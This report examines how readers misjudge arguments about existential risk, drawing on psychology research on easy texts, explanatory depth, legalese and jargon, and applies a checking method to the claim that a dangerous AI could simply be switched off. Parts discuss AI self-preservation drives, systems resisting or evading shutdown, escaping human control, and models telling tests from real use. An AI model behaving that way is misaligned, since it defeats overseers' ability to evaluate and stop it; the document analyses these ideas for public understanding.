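# Judging complex arguments about existential risk: when experts overcomplicate and when laypeople oversimplify

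## The two mistakes and why existential-risk claims invite both

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are among the usual candidates. Most people who have to form a view on these risks, as voters, officials or journalists, are laypeople with no training in the relevant field. They depend on specialists' arguments, which are often shortened and disputed by other specialists. Most recent examples come from the dispute over AI.

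People can misjudge arguments about existential risk in two ways. Overcomplication is making an argument harder to follow than its content requires. Overtrivialisation is treating a hard question as settled by a simple consideration that does not settle it. Overcomplication is more common among experts and overtrivialisation among laypeople, though either group can make both mistakes.

In 2020, a reader of the economics site Econlib described a case of overcomplication at work. He had solved an analytical problem in two days with a fairly simple method. His manager did not believe the answer and kept adding complications to the model, though the answer stayed the same each time. After six months, they ended up with the original result. We have only his side of the story, and the first round of checking was probably reasonable, since nobody could know beforehand that the extra detail would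 change nothing.

The engineer Luu gives an example of overtrivialisation in *Cocktail party ideas*, describing programmers who envy civil engineers for their predictable work. One of them wrote that nobody thinks about moving the end of a bridge midway through construction. The software writer Hillel Wayne then interviewed a civil engineer who had had to move a bridge. Luu argues that people who understand a topic only superficially assume it is no more complex than their understanding of it.

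### Subject, argument and wording

"Complex" can describe a subject, an argument about it, or the wording of that argument. In the post that prompted the office story, the economist Bryan Caplan defended a short syllogism: an issue is complicated, someone's perspective on it is not, therefore that perspective is wrong. One reader replied that electricity is complicated and flipping a light switch is not, so by this reasoning the switch will not turn on the light. Caplan's defence was that he objected to simple thinking, not to simple conclusions. For example, he wants San Francisco to deregulate housing radically, which is a simple conclusion, but he disagrees with anyone who adds that a free market would give everyone a mansion.

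That repair explains how a complex subject can have a simple correct answer, but it is little use as a filter. Another reader pointed out that everyone in a dispute claims to have thought carefully. Finding out who really has means studying the arguments, and anyone who has done that no longer needs the rule.

Complicated wording can make a simple subject seem hard, as when a tenancy agreement takes ninety words to forbid noise after eleven at night. But some ideas are easy to state and still hard to assess. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to share some sub-goals, such as self-preservation, because almost any goal is easier for an agent to reach if it isn't switched off. Whether this holds for the AI systems that people will actually build is a difficult question, however plainly the idea is worded.

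### Four outcomes

In this report, an argument is sound if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as its author claims. A layperson can accept or reject an argument whether or not it is sound.

| | Layperson accepts | Layperson rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Argument is sound** | Right, though perhaps only on trust | Wrong, through overtrivialisation or because hard wording put the reader off |
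| **Argument is unsound** | Wrong, through awe at the difficulty or because a short version was appealing | Right, though perhaps for a bad reason |

Overcomplication can therefore drive readers away from a sound argument as well as win them over to a bad one. Oversimplification can likewise lead people to accept an argument as well as dismiss it. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a "second species" argument: humans dominate other animals through superior cognitive and coordination abilities, AI will in effect be a species with even greater abilities, and so AI will dominate humans. Anyone who accepts the conclusion on that basis alone has settled a hard question with an analogy. The same list includes the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. People can reach the opposite conclusion just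 as quickly by saying "We can always switch it off." Short versions on both sides also benefit from the easiness effect, in which readers tend to find an easy text more credible and trust their own judgment of it more.

Experts can become laypeople just outside their own field, even in closely related work. Luu recalls a doctoral student in computer architecture, close to graduating, who asked why the chip company where Luu worked did not "just staple two cores together". The company had already spent more than a year on the problem, and Luu estimates that joining two cores at least doubles the work of testing a chip.

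Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something similar among 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, but 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (In the abstract, 21% is the share who had heard of it, but in the results it is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Yet 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so some experts must have accepted roughly the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing what the term meant. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less about machine learning than the others, but there were only about ten of them.

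Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence is thin. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and knowing the term was weakly correlated (0.23 in size) with disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

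### Why the usual checks fail

Laypeople can often judge experts by results, such as whether bridges stand or weather forecasts come true, without following their arguments. There is no such record for existential catastrophe because one has never happened. Its absence is also less reassuring than it seems, because anyone alive to check would find that humans had not gone extinct, however high the past risk had been.

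Such an event could also happen only once, which rules out learning from the first failure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares two computer scientists' views on this point. Yann LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Roman Yampolskiy answers that computer security allows recovery from mistakes, while an existential risk gives no second chance. LeCun's historical pattern is evidence about recoverable harms, so it bears on the dispute only if failures of advanced AI would also be recoverable, which is part of what the two men disagree about.

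Waiting for proof defeats the purpose of a warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so even the partial checks available might miss a dangerous capability.

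Some sceptics think the absence of warning signs is evidence against an AI catastrophe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years without recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly improving themselves) or strategic misalignment should lower anyone's estimate of near-term catastrophe. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend. It is reasonable to argue that a theory becomes less credible if it predicts signs by now and they have not appeared. But a theory about systems more capable than any yet built predicted very little about 1990, so most of the sixty years provide almost no evidence against it. The factual premise also describes the record as it stood in late 2025, so readers have to check it against what has happened since.

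Existential risk offers so little to observe that people must judge it mostly by argument. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. When optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk, about two-thirds of their root disagreements concerned forecasts or causal claims, and only 19% concerned current facts. Experts who cannot point to a result are apt to answer each objection by adding another step to the argument, while laypeople who cannot check a result compare the risk to something familiar, such as a film or the last failed prophecy. The length of an argument is a poor guide to which side is at fault, since across all the AI risks the guests discussed, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. About three-quarters of all conclusions relied on at least one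 premise that the speaker had not stated.

### The basic argument about AI, and the main sceptical position

The argument that AI Impacts list first takes four steps, of which the last is the conclusion:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
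4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future, and will direct it against the long-run welfare of humans.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the reasons behind a similar outline before attacking it. Systems that pursue goals are worth money because their owners can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal. A system with a bad goal may also be useful for a while. For example, a system that maximises company revenue could profit the company for some time before it could pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Power might then pass to such systems quickly, through some decisive technology, or gradually, as they accumulated resources.

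Her objections are as specific as the reasons. "Goal-directed" covers everything from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees, and buyers may prefer systems much less goal-directed than that machine. Humans differ in their own goals, so an AI system's goals need only be close enough to human ones, though nobody knows how close that is.

Some arguments for concern are much simpler. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports one by Alex Flint: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the risk, and we should therefore take precautions. Refuting the claim that AI systems will have bad goals would not refute this argument, but its conclusion is also much weaker.

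The best-known sceptical position is that of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology*. With the help of a summary by a critic, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, it also goes into four steps:

1. Inventing an AI method, turning it into applications and getting people to adopt them happen on different timescales, and large economic and social effects will come slowly.
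2. People and organisations will keep control meanwhile, and a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.
3. "Superintelligence", as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea, and keeping control of AI requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.
4. Governments should therefore reduce uncertainty and build resilience, because drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

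Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same work, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risk that "we have work to do but we're on track". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the alarmed side, attacks much the same theses, including slow adoption and the claim that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a reader who takes "normal" to mean that AI will matter little is judging a claim that is easier to answer than the one they make.

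### Credence and conditional probability

Simply accepting or rejecting claims like these is too coarse. A credence is finer-grained because it is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Field cites credences in AI-caused existential catastrophe that range from 99% (Yampolskiy) to below 1% (LeCun).

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. Multiplying P(B) by P(A | B) therefore gives the probability of both.

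Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will build AI capable of seizing power, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone does. Ben puts these chances at 90% and 5%. If catastrophe can't happen any other way, Ana's overall estimate of its probability is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, and Ben's is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. Their overall estimates are close, but if they learned that such a system existed, Ana's would jump to 50% and Ben's would rise only to 5%.

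### What each mistake costs

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of averting a $1,000 billion loss if that loss is coming. Let *p* be the probability that it is coming. The expected benefit, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is *p* × 0.1 × $1,000 billion, or $100*p* billion. This exceeds the precaution's cost when *p* is greater than 1%.

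Suppose spending 1 unit on a precaution would prevent a loss of 100. If the evidence supports a 5% risk and a layperson dismisses the argument, they save 1 unit but accept an expected loss of 5, for a net loss of 4. If the evidence supports only a 0.1% risk and they take the precaution because of an elaborate argument, they spend 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.1, for a net loss of 0.9. On these figures, wrongly dismissing a risk can lose up to 99 units, while wrongly accepting one can lose at most 1.

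That lopsidedness depends on the inputs. If the precaution also held back useful medicines and so cost 20 units, the threshold would rise to 20%. If it had a 1% chance of working instead of 10%, the threshold would be 10%. For a catastrophe without precedent, the chance of success is as much a guess as the risk. The calculation also assumes that the precaution is harmless, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny of drastic measures. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the precaution itself caused the same loss would add 1 unit to its expected cost and roughly double the threshold. Waiting may also be valuable if a year's delay would show which precautions work.

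The size of the loss creates a different problem. If the loss rises from 1,000 units to a million, the precaution is worth taking at a risk of one in 100,000, so anyone who can describe a large enough disaster needs hardly any argument that it is likely. Two people could use the same calculation to demand opposite policies, if one fears a catastrophe from advanced AI and the other fears a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped.

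## Checking how well you understand the argument

A reader who finds an argument about human extinction obvious, or obviously silly, may be right, but they may also have read an easy version of it. It makes sense to rule that out before judging anyone else's reasoning. Psychologists have studied two errors that get in the way. People can draw the wrong conclusions from a text that is easy to read, and they can misjudge how much they already understand.

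### The easiness effect

The easiness effect makes readers of a simple text find it more credible, trust their own judgment more, and feel less need to ask an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) describes two mechanisms that might cause it. The first is that readers infer from a simple text that its subject is simple. Someone who follows a two-minute account of how vaccines work decides that vaccines must be fairly simple, and so feels equipped to judge claims about them. The second is fluency, the feeling that a text is easy to read. Fluent text seems familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements as true and mistake the feeling of familiarity for knowledge.

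The first mechanism is a bad inference, so warning readers that the subject is harder than it looks should correct it. The second is a feeling, which may persist despite the warning. In earlier experiments, such warnings reduced the effect but didn't remove it. We would expect this if both mechanisms were at work, though other explanations would fit too.

*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment. 73 Germans read four scenarios in which a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. After each scenario, they read a published article on the question. Two of the articles came from outlets for specialists and two from the popular press. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) reports that the researchers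 reprinted the articles word for word and hid where they had appeared. Participants found both kinds credible, but after reading the popular articles they agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own judgment and were less likely to say that they needed an expert.

Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected that 73 people is a small sample. That is fair, but each person read both kinds of article, which makes the comparison more sensitive than if each had read only one. A bigger problem is that a tabloid story and a digest for doctors can also differ in detail and in how confidently they make their claims, so ease of understanding may not have caused the difference.

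Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar used more closely matched material. They turned the summaries of four psychology papers into animated videos of about two minutes each, one version with the scientific wording and one in plain language. Their 179 participants were students in subjects other than psychology. Chance decided which version each student watched, and also whether they first saw a 4.5-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to resist it. That gives four groups, or a two-by-two design. The students then rated the videos from 1 to 7:

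| Average rating | Plain language | Scientific wording |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is comprehensible | 5.68 | 5.13 |
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 |
| I can decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 |

The last difference was small enough to be due to chance. Even the plain-language group scored below the midpoint of 4 on both questions about their own competence, so easy wording reduced these students' doubts but did not make them confident.

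The explanatory video made no detectable difference. Students who had seen it rated their ability to evaluate the studies at 3.26, against 3.33 for those who had not. Videos that reduced other biases often ran for half an hour or more, so a longer one might work here too. Still, readers who have just learned about the easiness effect have no good reason to think they are immune to it.

### When easy texts do not persuade

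Prior beliefs seem to matter a lot. Scharrer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, recruited 43 students who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change. Each student read four short texts. Two attributed climate change to a human cause (methane emissions or deforestation) and two to a natural one (solar cycles or changes in the earth's orbit). In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations, and the other replaced them with everyday words.

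Easy wording raised the students' trust in the author and in their own judgment, but only when the text matched their existing views. When the text gave a natural cause, wording made no detectable difference. Their agreement with the claim itself followed a similar pattern, but the result was statistically borderline. The students also had good reason to resist the texts they disagreed with, since climate scientists reject those claims. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would be as careful with an unwelcome claim that was true.

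About a third of the students who explained their judgment of a difficult text in writing mentioned how hard it was to understand, while only a few mentioned ease after an easy one. People apparently notice difficulty much more than ease, so the easiness effect would be hard to catch by introspection. This suggests that readers have most reason to distrust their own reaction when a clear text supports what they already believe, as when someone worried about AI reads an essay predicting disaster or a sceptic reads a column mocking that prediction.

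The largest of these experiments found that easiness had no effect on readers' trust in a text or its author. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023) preregistered the study, *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data. They gave 1,467 lay readers four short research summaries and varied separately how easy the writing was and how scientific it looked. A more scientific style raised trust in both the text and its author.

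This result deserves a lot of weight on the question of credibility because the study had eight times as many participants as Salzmann's. It may not settle the question, because the summaries were all meant for lay readers and the "difficult" ones may not have been very difficult. It also concerns readers' trust in texts and authors rather than in themselves. The evidence that easy texts make people more confident in their own judgment is less contested, and that effect is the more dangerous one for a reader deciding whether to look further into a possible catastrophe. The finding about scientific style points to the opposite risk, that an argument can gain trust by looking technical.

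### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can overrate their understanding without having read anything. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's mistaken belief that they can explain how something works, which lasts until they try. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they wrote the explanations than before.

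Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures far more accurately than their understanding of how things work. Someone who says they know the capital of Peru or the plot of a film usually does. Much of what people pick up about existential risk is fact or story, such as who signed which warning, which forecast failed or what happened in a film. They may be right that they know all that, but whether an AI system could escape human control is a question about how things work, and there the same feeling of knowing is much less reliable.

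One reason for the illusion may be that "how does it work?" can mean either how to use something or how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who wants to know which buttons to press and doesn't care about short-range radio waves. A person who can operate a device may therefore believe that they also understand its mechanism. Knowing how to turn something off is knowledge of how to use it, but judging whether that would end a particular danger requires understanding the mechanism.

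Later work complicates the original finding. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments in which people rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The average ratings, again on a seven-point scale, fell by these amounts:

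| | Item they explained | Items they did not explain | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After people explained how a zip works, their ratings of how well they understood helicopters fell about as much as their ratings for zips, so the drop can't come only from noticing gaps in their knowledge of zips. Ratings also fell, though by less, among people who had only copied a paragraph, so rating oneself twice seems to lower the score somewhat. In the third experiment, which included snow, earthquakes and the effects of trade with China, ratings for the item people had explained fell barely more than the comparison group's.

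The effect is therefore real but small, and much of it looks like a general loss of confidence. So feeling humbled after trying to explain an AI argument is weak evidence of how well one understands that particular argument. The written explanation is better evidence, because one can check whether it leaves out a step.

### Experts overrate their explanations too

Training does not reliably stop people from overestimating how well they understand something. *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016) found that expertise made people more confident that they could explain things, and that they were surprised by how little they understood once they wrote full explanations. Better-educated people accurately judged their understanding of topics that were merely familiar, but overrated their understanding of topics related to what they had studied at college. College graduates are not leading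 researchers, so the result applies more to well-informed amateurs than to a professor with thirty years in the field. It does fit experts who move slightly outside their own work, like the doctoral student who wanted to staple two processor cores together.

The evidence about researchers themselves is mostly historical. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that most scientists believe they understand more than they do, and that a precise model which predicts well strengthens this illusion. They describe how someone asked Isaac Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave for it was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

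Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, doubts that gaps in scientists' explanations amount to an illusion of understanding. All explanations are incomplete, and a scientist who treats theories as provisional already knows that. Both sides accept that explanations have gaps and disagree about whether scientists are aware of them. Heck recommends preregistration and formal models to find where understanding fails, but this depends on having something to test. Shiffrin and colleagues point out that aircraft makers test their designs in wind tunnels because they won't rely on equations alone. Nobody can run such a test on human extinction, so an expert's mistaken explanation of it could go uncorrected for a long time.

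An expert who explains an argument fluently may have the same gap in understanding as the listener. Shiffrin and colleagues list two illusions that make this hard to spot. People who know they don't fully understand something still assume that the best experts do, and people who receive an explanation assume it is correct and complete.

### Explanations from chatbots

Many people now meet these arguments through a chatbot, which can rewrite a difficult paper at whatever level they ask for. They may well make the same errors there, partly because the answer is easy to read. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when somebody else does the explaining. Meyers and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people mistake access to knowledge, for instance through a phone, for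 their own knowledge.

None of the experiments above used a chatbot, so this is an inference from experiments with texts and videos. Conversation might even help, since a reader can ask about the exact step that puzzles them. Whether it helps probably depends on who does the explaining. Asking for a summary and agreeing with it doesn't test a reader's understanding. If they write their own explanation first and then ask the chatbot to find the weakest step, they have at least produced something that can turn out to be wrong, though the chatbot's criticism needs checking too.

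### A test on paper

The research suggests a way for readers to check their understanding. It takes perhaps half an hour and works equally well on an argument they accept and on their reason for rejecting one.

1. Write down the claim in one sentence.
2. Put the source away, and write out the mechanism from the first event to the last, saying how each step brings about the next.
3. Mark every gap. Words such as "somehow" and "just" often hide one, and so do terms you can't define. Mark separately any step that you believe only because someone you trust believes it.
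4. Change one detail of the case and see whether your explanation still gives a sensible answer.
5. Write the strongest opposing case, in a form that its supporters would accept, and note which of your steps it attacks.
6. Reopen the source and see whether it fills your gaps.

The second step closely follows the instructions in the experiments on explanatory depth, and the fourth guards against Newton's mistake. The fifth draws on the climate texts, where students were less sure of their judgment when a text contradicted them, even if it was easy to read. None of these experiments tested the six steps together, so the case for the procedure rests on the evidence for individual steps.

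In the last step, the reader starts to find out whether they or the author made the mistake. If the source explains a step that the reader left blank, the reader has been judging an argument they had not understood. If the source doesn't explain that step either, the argument may be incomplete, or its author may have assumed knowledge that other specialists share. If the reader's version is much shorter than the source's but reaches the same conclusion with nothing missing, the source may be overcomplicated. Readers can easily miss a gap in their own version, though, because a detail that looks unnecessary may answer an objection they haven't thought of.

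Not every gap in your understanding matters. Shiffrin and colleagues observe that even a simple question like "What is water?" leads to molecules, then atoms, then an endless series of further explanations. They also note that people have used the real complexity of the climate to dismiss human responsibility for warming altogether. Demanding the complete mechanism before accepting anything is a way to dismiss a sound argument. It is reasonable to stop when no plausible answer to the remaining question would change the conclusion.

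### Trying it on "we could just switch it off"

Suppose a reader rejects the argument for AI catastrophe because people could always switch a dangerous system off. When asked how this would work, the reader writes, "If it did something dangerous, the company would notice and turn off the servers." This explanation depends on at least six things, though it sounds like one step, and the reader has to be able to answer questions about each.

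| What the reply assumes | What the writer must be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Somebody notices the danger | Who is watching, and what would they see? Would a system with the wrong goal look different from one that was working properly? |
| They notice in time | How long is it from the first sign to damage that nobody can undo? |
| Somebody decides to stop the system | Who has the authority? What else stops working when the system does, and who pays for that? |
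| The shutdown reaches all of it | Where does the system run? Are there other copies, and who holds them? |
| The system does not prevent the shutdown | What could it do with the access it has, and would it have any reason to? |
| The danger ends when the system stops | What has it already set in motion that would carry on without it? |

None of these questions refutes the reply, and some are easy to answer in particular cases. A system that runs only in its maker's data centre is easier to stop than one whose files thousands of people have downloaded. Changing one detail shows how much an answer depends on the case the writer had in mind. Someone who pictured a chatbot, which its users could do without for a week, could try again with a system that helps run a power grid.

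The opposing case also has to be strong. The example of a robot that physically guards its own plug is easy to ridicule, and it challenges only the fifth assumption. A stronger objection is that nobody tries to switch the system off, because it is making money and seems to be working well. This challenges the first and third assumptions, and a writer who has prepared only for the robot example has no answer to it.

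Someone who gives the alarmed reply, "It would never let us switch it off", has to pass the same test by explaining how the system would learn that a shutdown was coming, what it could do about it and through what access, and why its training would leave it with a goal that a shutdown would frustrate. The strongest opposing case is that AI systems depend on chips, electricity and staff under human control, and that weaker systems would probably try to resist first and fail, and their makers would see it. "Because it is smarter than we are" does not answer any of that, since it doesn't explain how the extra intelligence would stop someone from cutting the power.

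## Separating difficult wording from a difficult subject

A reader may be unable to reconstruct an argument because the subject is hard or because the prose is bad. To find out which, they can reword the argument without changing its content and see how much of the difficulty goes away. Researchers have measured this most directly with legal documents, which make a good test case because lawyers can judge whether a reworded contract still imposes the same obligations.

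### How much of legal difficulty is wording

The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson began by comparing contracts with nine other kinds of English, about 10 million words in all, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*. Contracts had far more of four features that people tend to blame for legalese: rare words, passive verbs, odd capitalisation and centre-embedding, which means putting one clause in the middle of another. MIT News' *Objection* gives an example from the research, which in a shortened form goes like this:

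> If any payment by the company (all such payments, including those under section 3(a), being the "Total Payments") would be subject to excise tax, the company shall reduce the severance pay.

In the original, the reader has to remember "any payment" through the whole definition before learning what happens to it. The plain version states the rule first and then defines "Total Payments" in a separate sentence, without losing any of the meaning.

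In one study, 184 people read contract excerpts with and without features suspected of making them difficult. Passive verbs and unusual capitalization did not make the excerpts harder to understand. Moving definitions out of the middle of sentences helped most, and replacing "lessee" with "tenant" also helped.

They later repeated the test with lawyers, 105 of them according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* gives the share of the content that each group could recall:

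| | Legalese | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | about 45% | over 50% |

Non-lawyers who read plain wording remembered at least as much as lawyers who read legalese. On this measure, a lawyer's advantage over a client is about as large as the disadvantage legalese creates. But plain wording doesn't remove every difficulty. Both groups still forgot around half of what they read in the plain versions, and remembering a clause is easier than understanding how it would affect a dispute.

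A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written, more likely to win a client's agreement and just as enforceable. The enforceability rating matters most here because it is the only check that the plain versions kept the original content. It is still an opinion rather than a court ruling, and Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that design flaws make the study misleading.

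### Why people write this way

If legal content required tangled sentences, people would produce them whenever they expressed that content. Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, tested this on people who were not lawyers. (The journal version had 286 participants, according to The Living Library, while the conference version, which the figures below come from, had 280.)

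In the first experiment, 200 people each wrote eight short texts. Some were laws against a crime such as arson or drunk driving, and others were stories about someone committing it. Centre-embedding appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories. Legalese might come from squeezing late additions into existing sentences, so for half the texts, the writers got some of the details only after finishing a draft. This made no detectable difference.

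A story is very different from a law, so the second experiment used a closer comparison. Eighty people wrote laws and also played a tour guide describing such laws to foreign visitors. This time the figures were 54.6% for the laws and 25.7% for the descriptions.

Martinez and colleagues conclude that convoluted syntax works like the rhymes in a magic spell, marking the text as having special authority. Adams is unconvinced. In *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, he points out that laws regulate conduct and so use more constrained prose than stories do. He also thinks the participants were more likely copying the turgid legal writing they had often seen. The experiments can't distinguish imitation from an urge to sound authoritative, and the two may not be very different.

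The same people could write more plainly about the same crimes when they were writing for a tourist, which shows that much, but not all, of the complicated wording was optional. The paper calls the two tasks only "plausibly equivalent" in conceptual complexity, and a tour guide can leave out an exception that a court would need.

### From law to science

These results apply only partly to scientific arguments. Martínez told MIT News that, of all the genres the team examined, including academic writing, legal texts had the most words that could have been simpler. Academic texts also had much less centre-embedding than laws. A scientific paper therefore has less difficulty that simpler wording could remove.

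"Lessee" has an everyday equivalent, but "reinforcement learning", which means training a system by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward, does not. Anyone who wants to replace the term has to explain it, and the explanation can be wrong or leave out the part that the argument relies on.

Readers may find a simplified text easier without learning more from it. *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics* reports that readers rated texts simplified with a computer tool as easier than the originals, at 2.55 against 2.28 on a four-point scale. But they did no better than readers of the originals on four of five true-or-false questions. On the fifth, 78% of them answered correctly, against 52% of the other group, but they had already led by 59% to 33% before reading, so both groups gained 19 points. Readers of the simplified text did do better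 on at least one multiple-choice question.

Plain wording also reveals little about the author. *From complexity to clarity* cites research in which people judged scientists to be more intelligent when they used simple words, such as "job" instead of "occupation". The preregistered study of research summaries found that a more scientific style can also raise trust. Both findings describe reactions to style, and good and bad arguments can be written in either style.

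### Jargon that stands in for an explanation

Difficult wording can also make a weak argument look better than it is. Cruz and Lombrozo tested when this happens in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people (*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, 2025).

The first experiment used circular explanations, which only restate what they are supposed to explain. One of the questions was why some sweets give off light when someone crushes them, and the circular answer was that crushing them can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third used the jargon instead of the plain words, which kept the length the same. Two further experiments did the same with partial explanations and with complete ones that described each step from cause to effect. Participants rated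 how satisfying they found each explanation, from 1 to 7, and jargon changed the average rating as follows:

| | Jargon added | Jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Circular explanation | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Partial explanation | no detectable change | −0.31 |
| Complete explanation | no detectable change | −0.39 |

Jargon therefore made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular and explained nothing. A circular explanation with jargon still scored well below a complete one without it. Replacing plain words with jargon also made even the circular explanations harder to understand.

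Cruz and Lombrozo propose that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. When asked directly, participants did see fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for both circular and complete explanations, so perceived expertise alone can't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying. The effect appeared even with invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of hydrolysis, which couldn't have taught participants anything about food waste.

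Two exercises each cut the advantage that jargon gave to circular explanations by about half. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required the mechanism missing from the explanation. In another, they wrote their own explanation. Readers who have tried to explain an argument and found a gap will probably still be somewhat more impressed by it than they should be.

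Jargon can also spread from one reader to the next. When people who had read jargon wrote their own explanations, fewer than a quarter of those explanations contained any. A new group of 421 people rated the explanations, and those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher for quality than those by people who hadn't read any. Someone who repeats a technical phrase from a podcast about AI may sound more convincing, even if they can't explain it.

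The experiments measured ratings rather than decisions and used only five scientific topics. Participants also had little reason to doubt that the jargon was genuine, whereas someone who already distrusts AI researchers may be suspicious of their terminology. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a reader who is satisfied by a term they don't understand may be treating it as a placeholder for something that experts know, which is reasonable if the experts do know it. In some of their experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert, which is the reverse of the easiness effect.

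### A rewriting test

These findings suggest a test that a reader can run on a single paragraph:

1. Replace each technical term with what it means. Use a definition from someone who accepts the argument, because a critic's definition may already contain the objection.
2. Ask how the cause produces the effect, and answer from the rewritten text alone.
3. See whether the conclusion still follows, and whether it is as strong as before.

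Another circular explanation was that burning scented candles causes bladder cancer by changing how bladder cells replicate, specifically their "base excision repair", which is one of the ways cells mend damaged DNA. Once the term is replaced with its meaning, it is easier to see that the explanation leaves out how a candle could interfere with DNA repair in the bladder. The complete version, which needs no jargon, is that burning the candle releases chemicals that can get into the body, attach to DNA and damage it.

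The same test works on claims about AI, such as the claim that an advanced AI system will seek power "because of instrumental convergence". If we replace the term with its meaning, the claim becomes that the system will seek power because agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, including power. That is nearly circular. Asking how this happens reveals the missing step, that power helps with almost any goal. A reader can then ask whether the system would pursue any goal for long enough to make power worth having, and whether the drawbacks of seeking it would outweigh the benefits.

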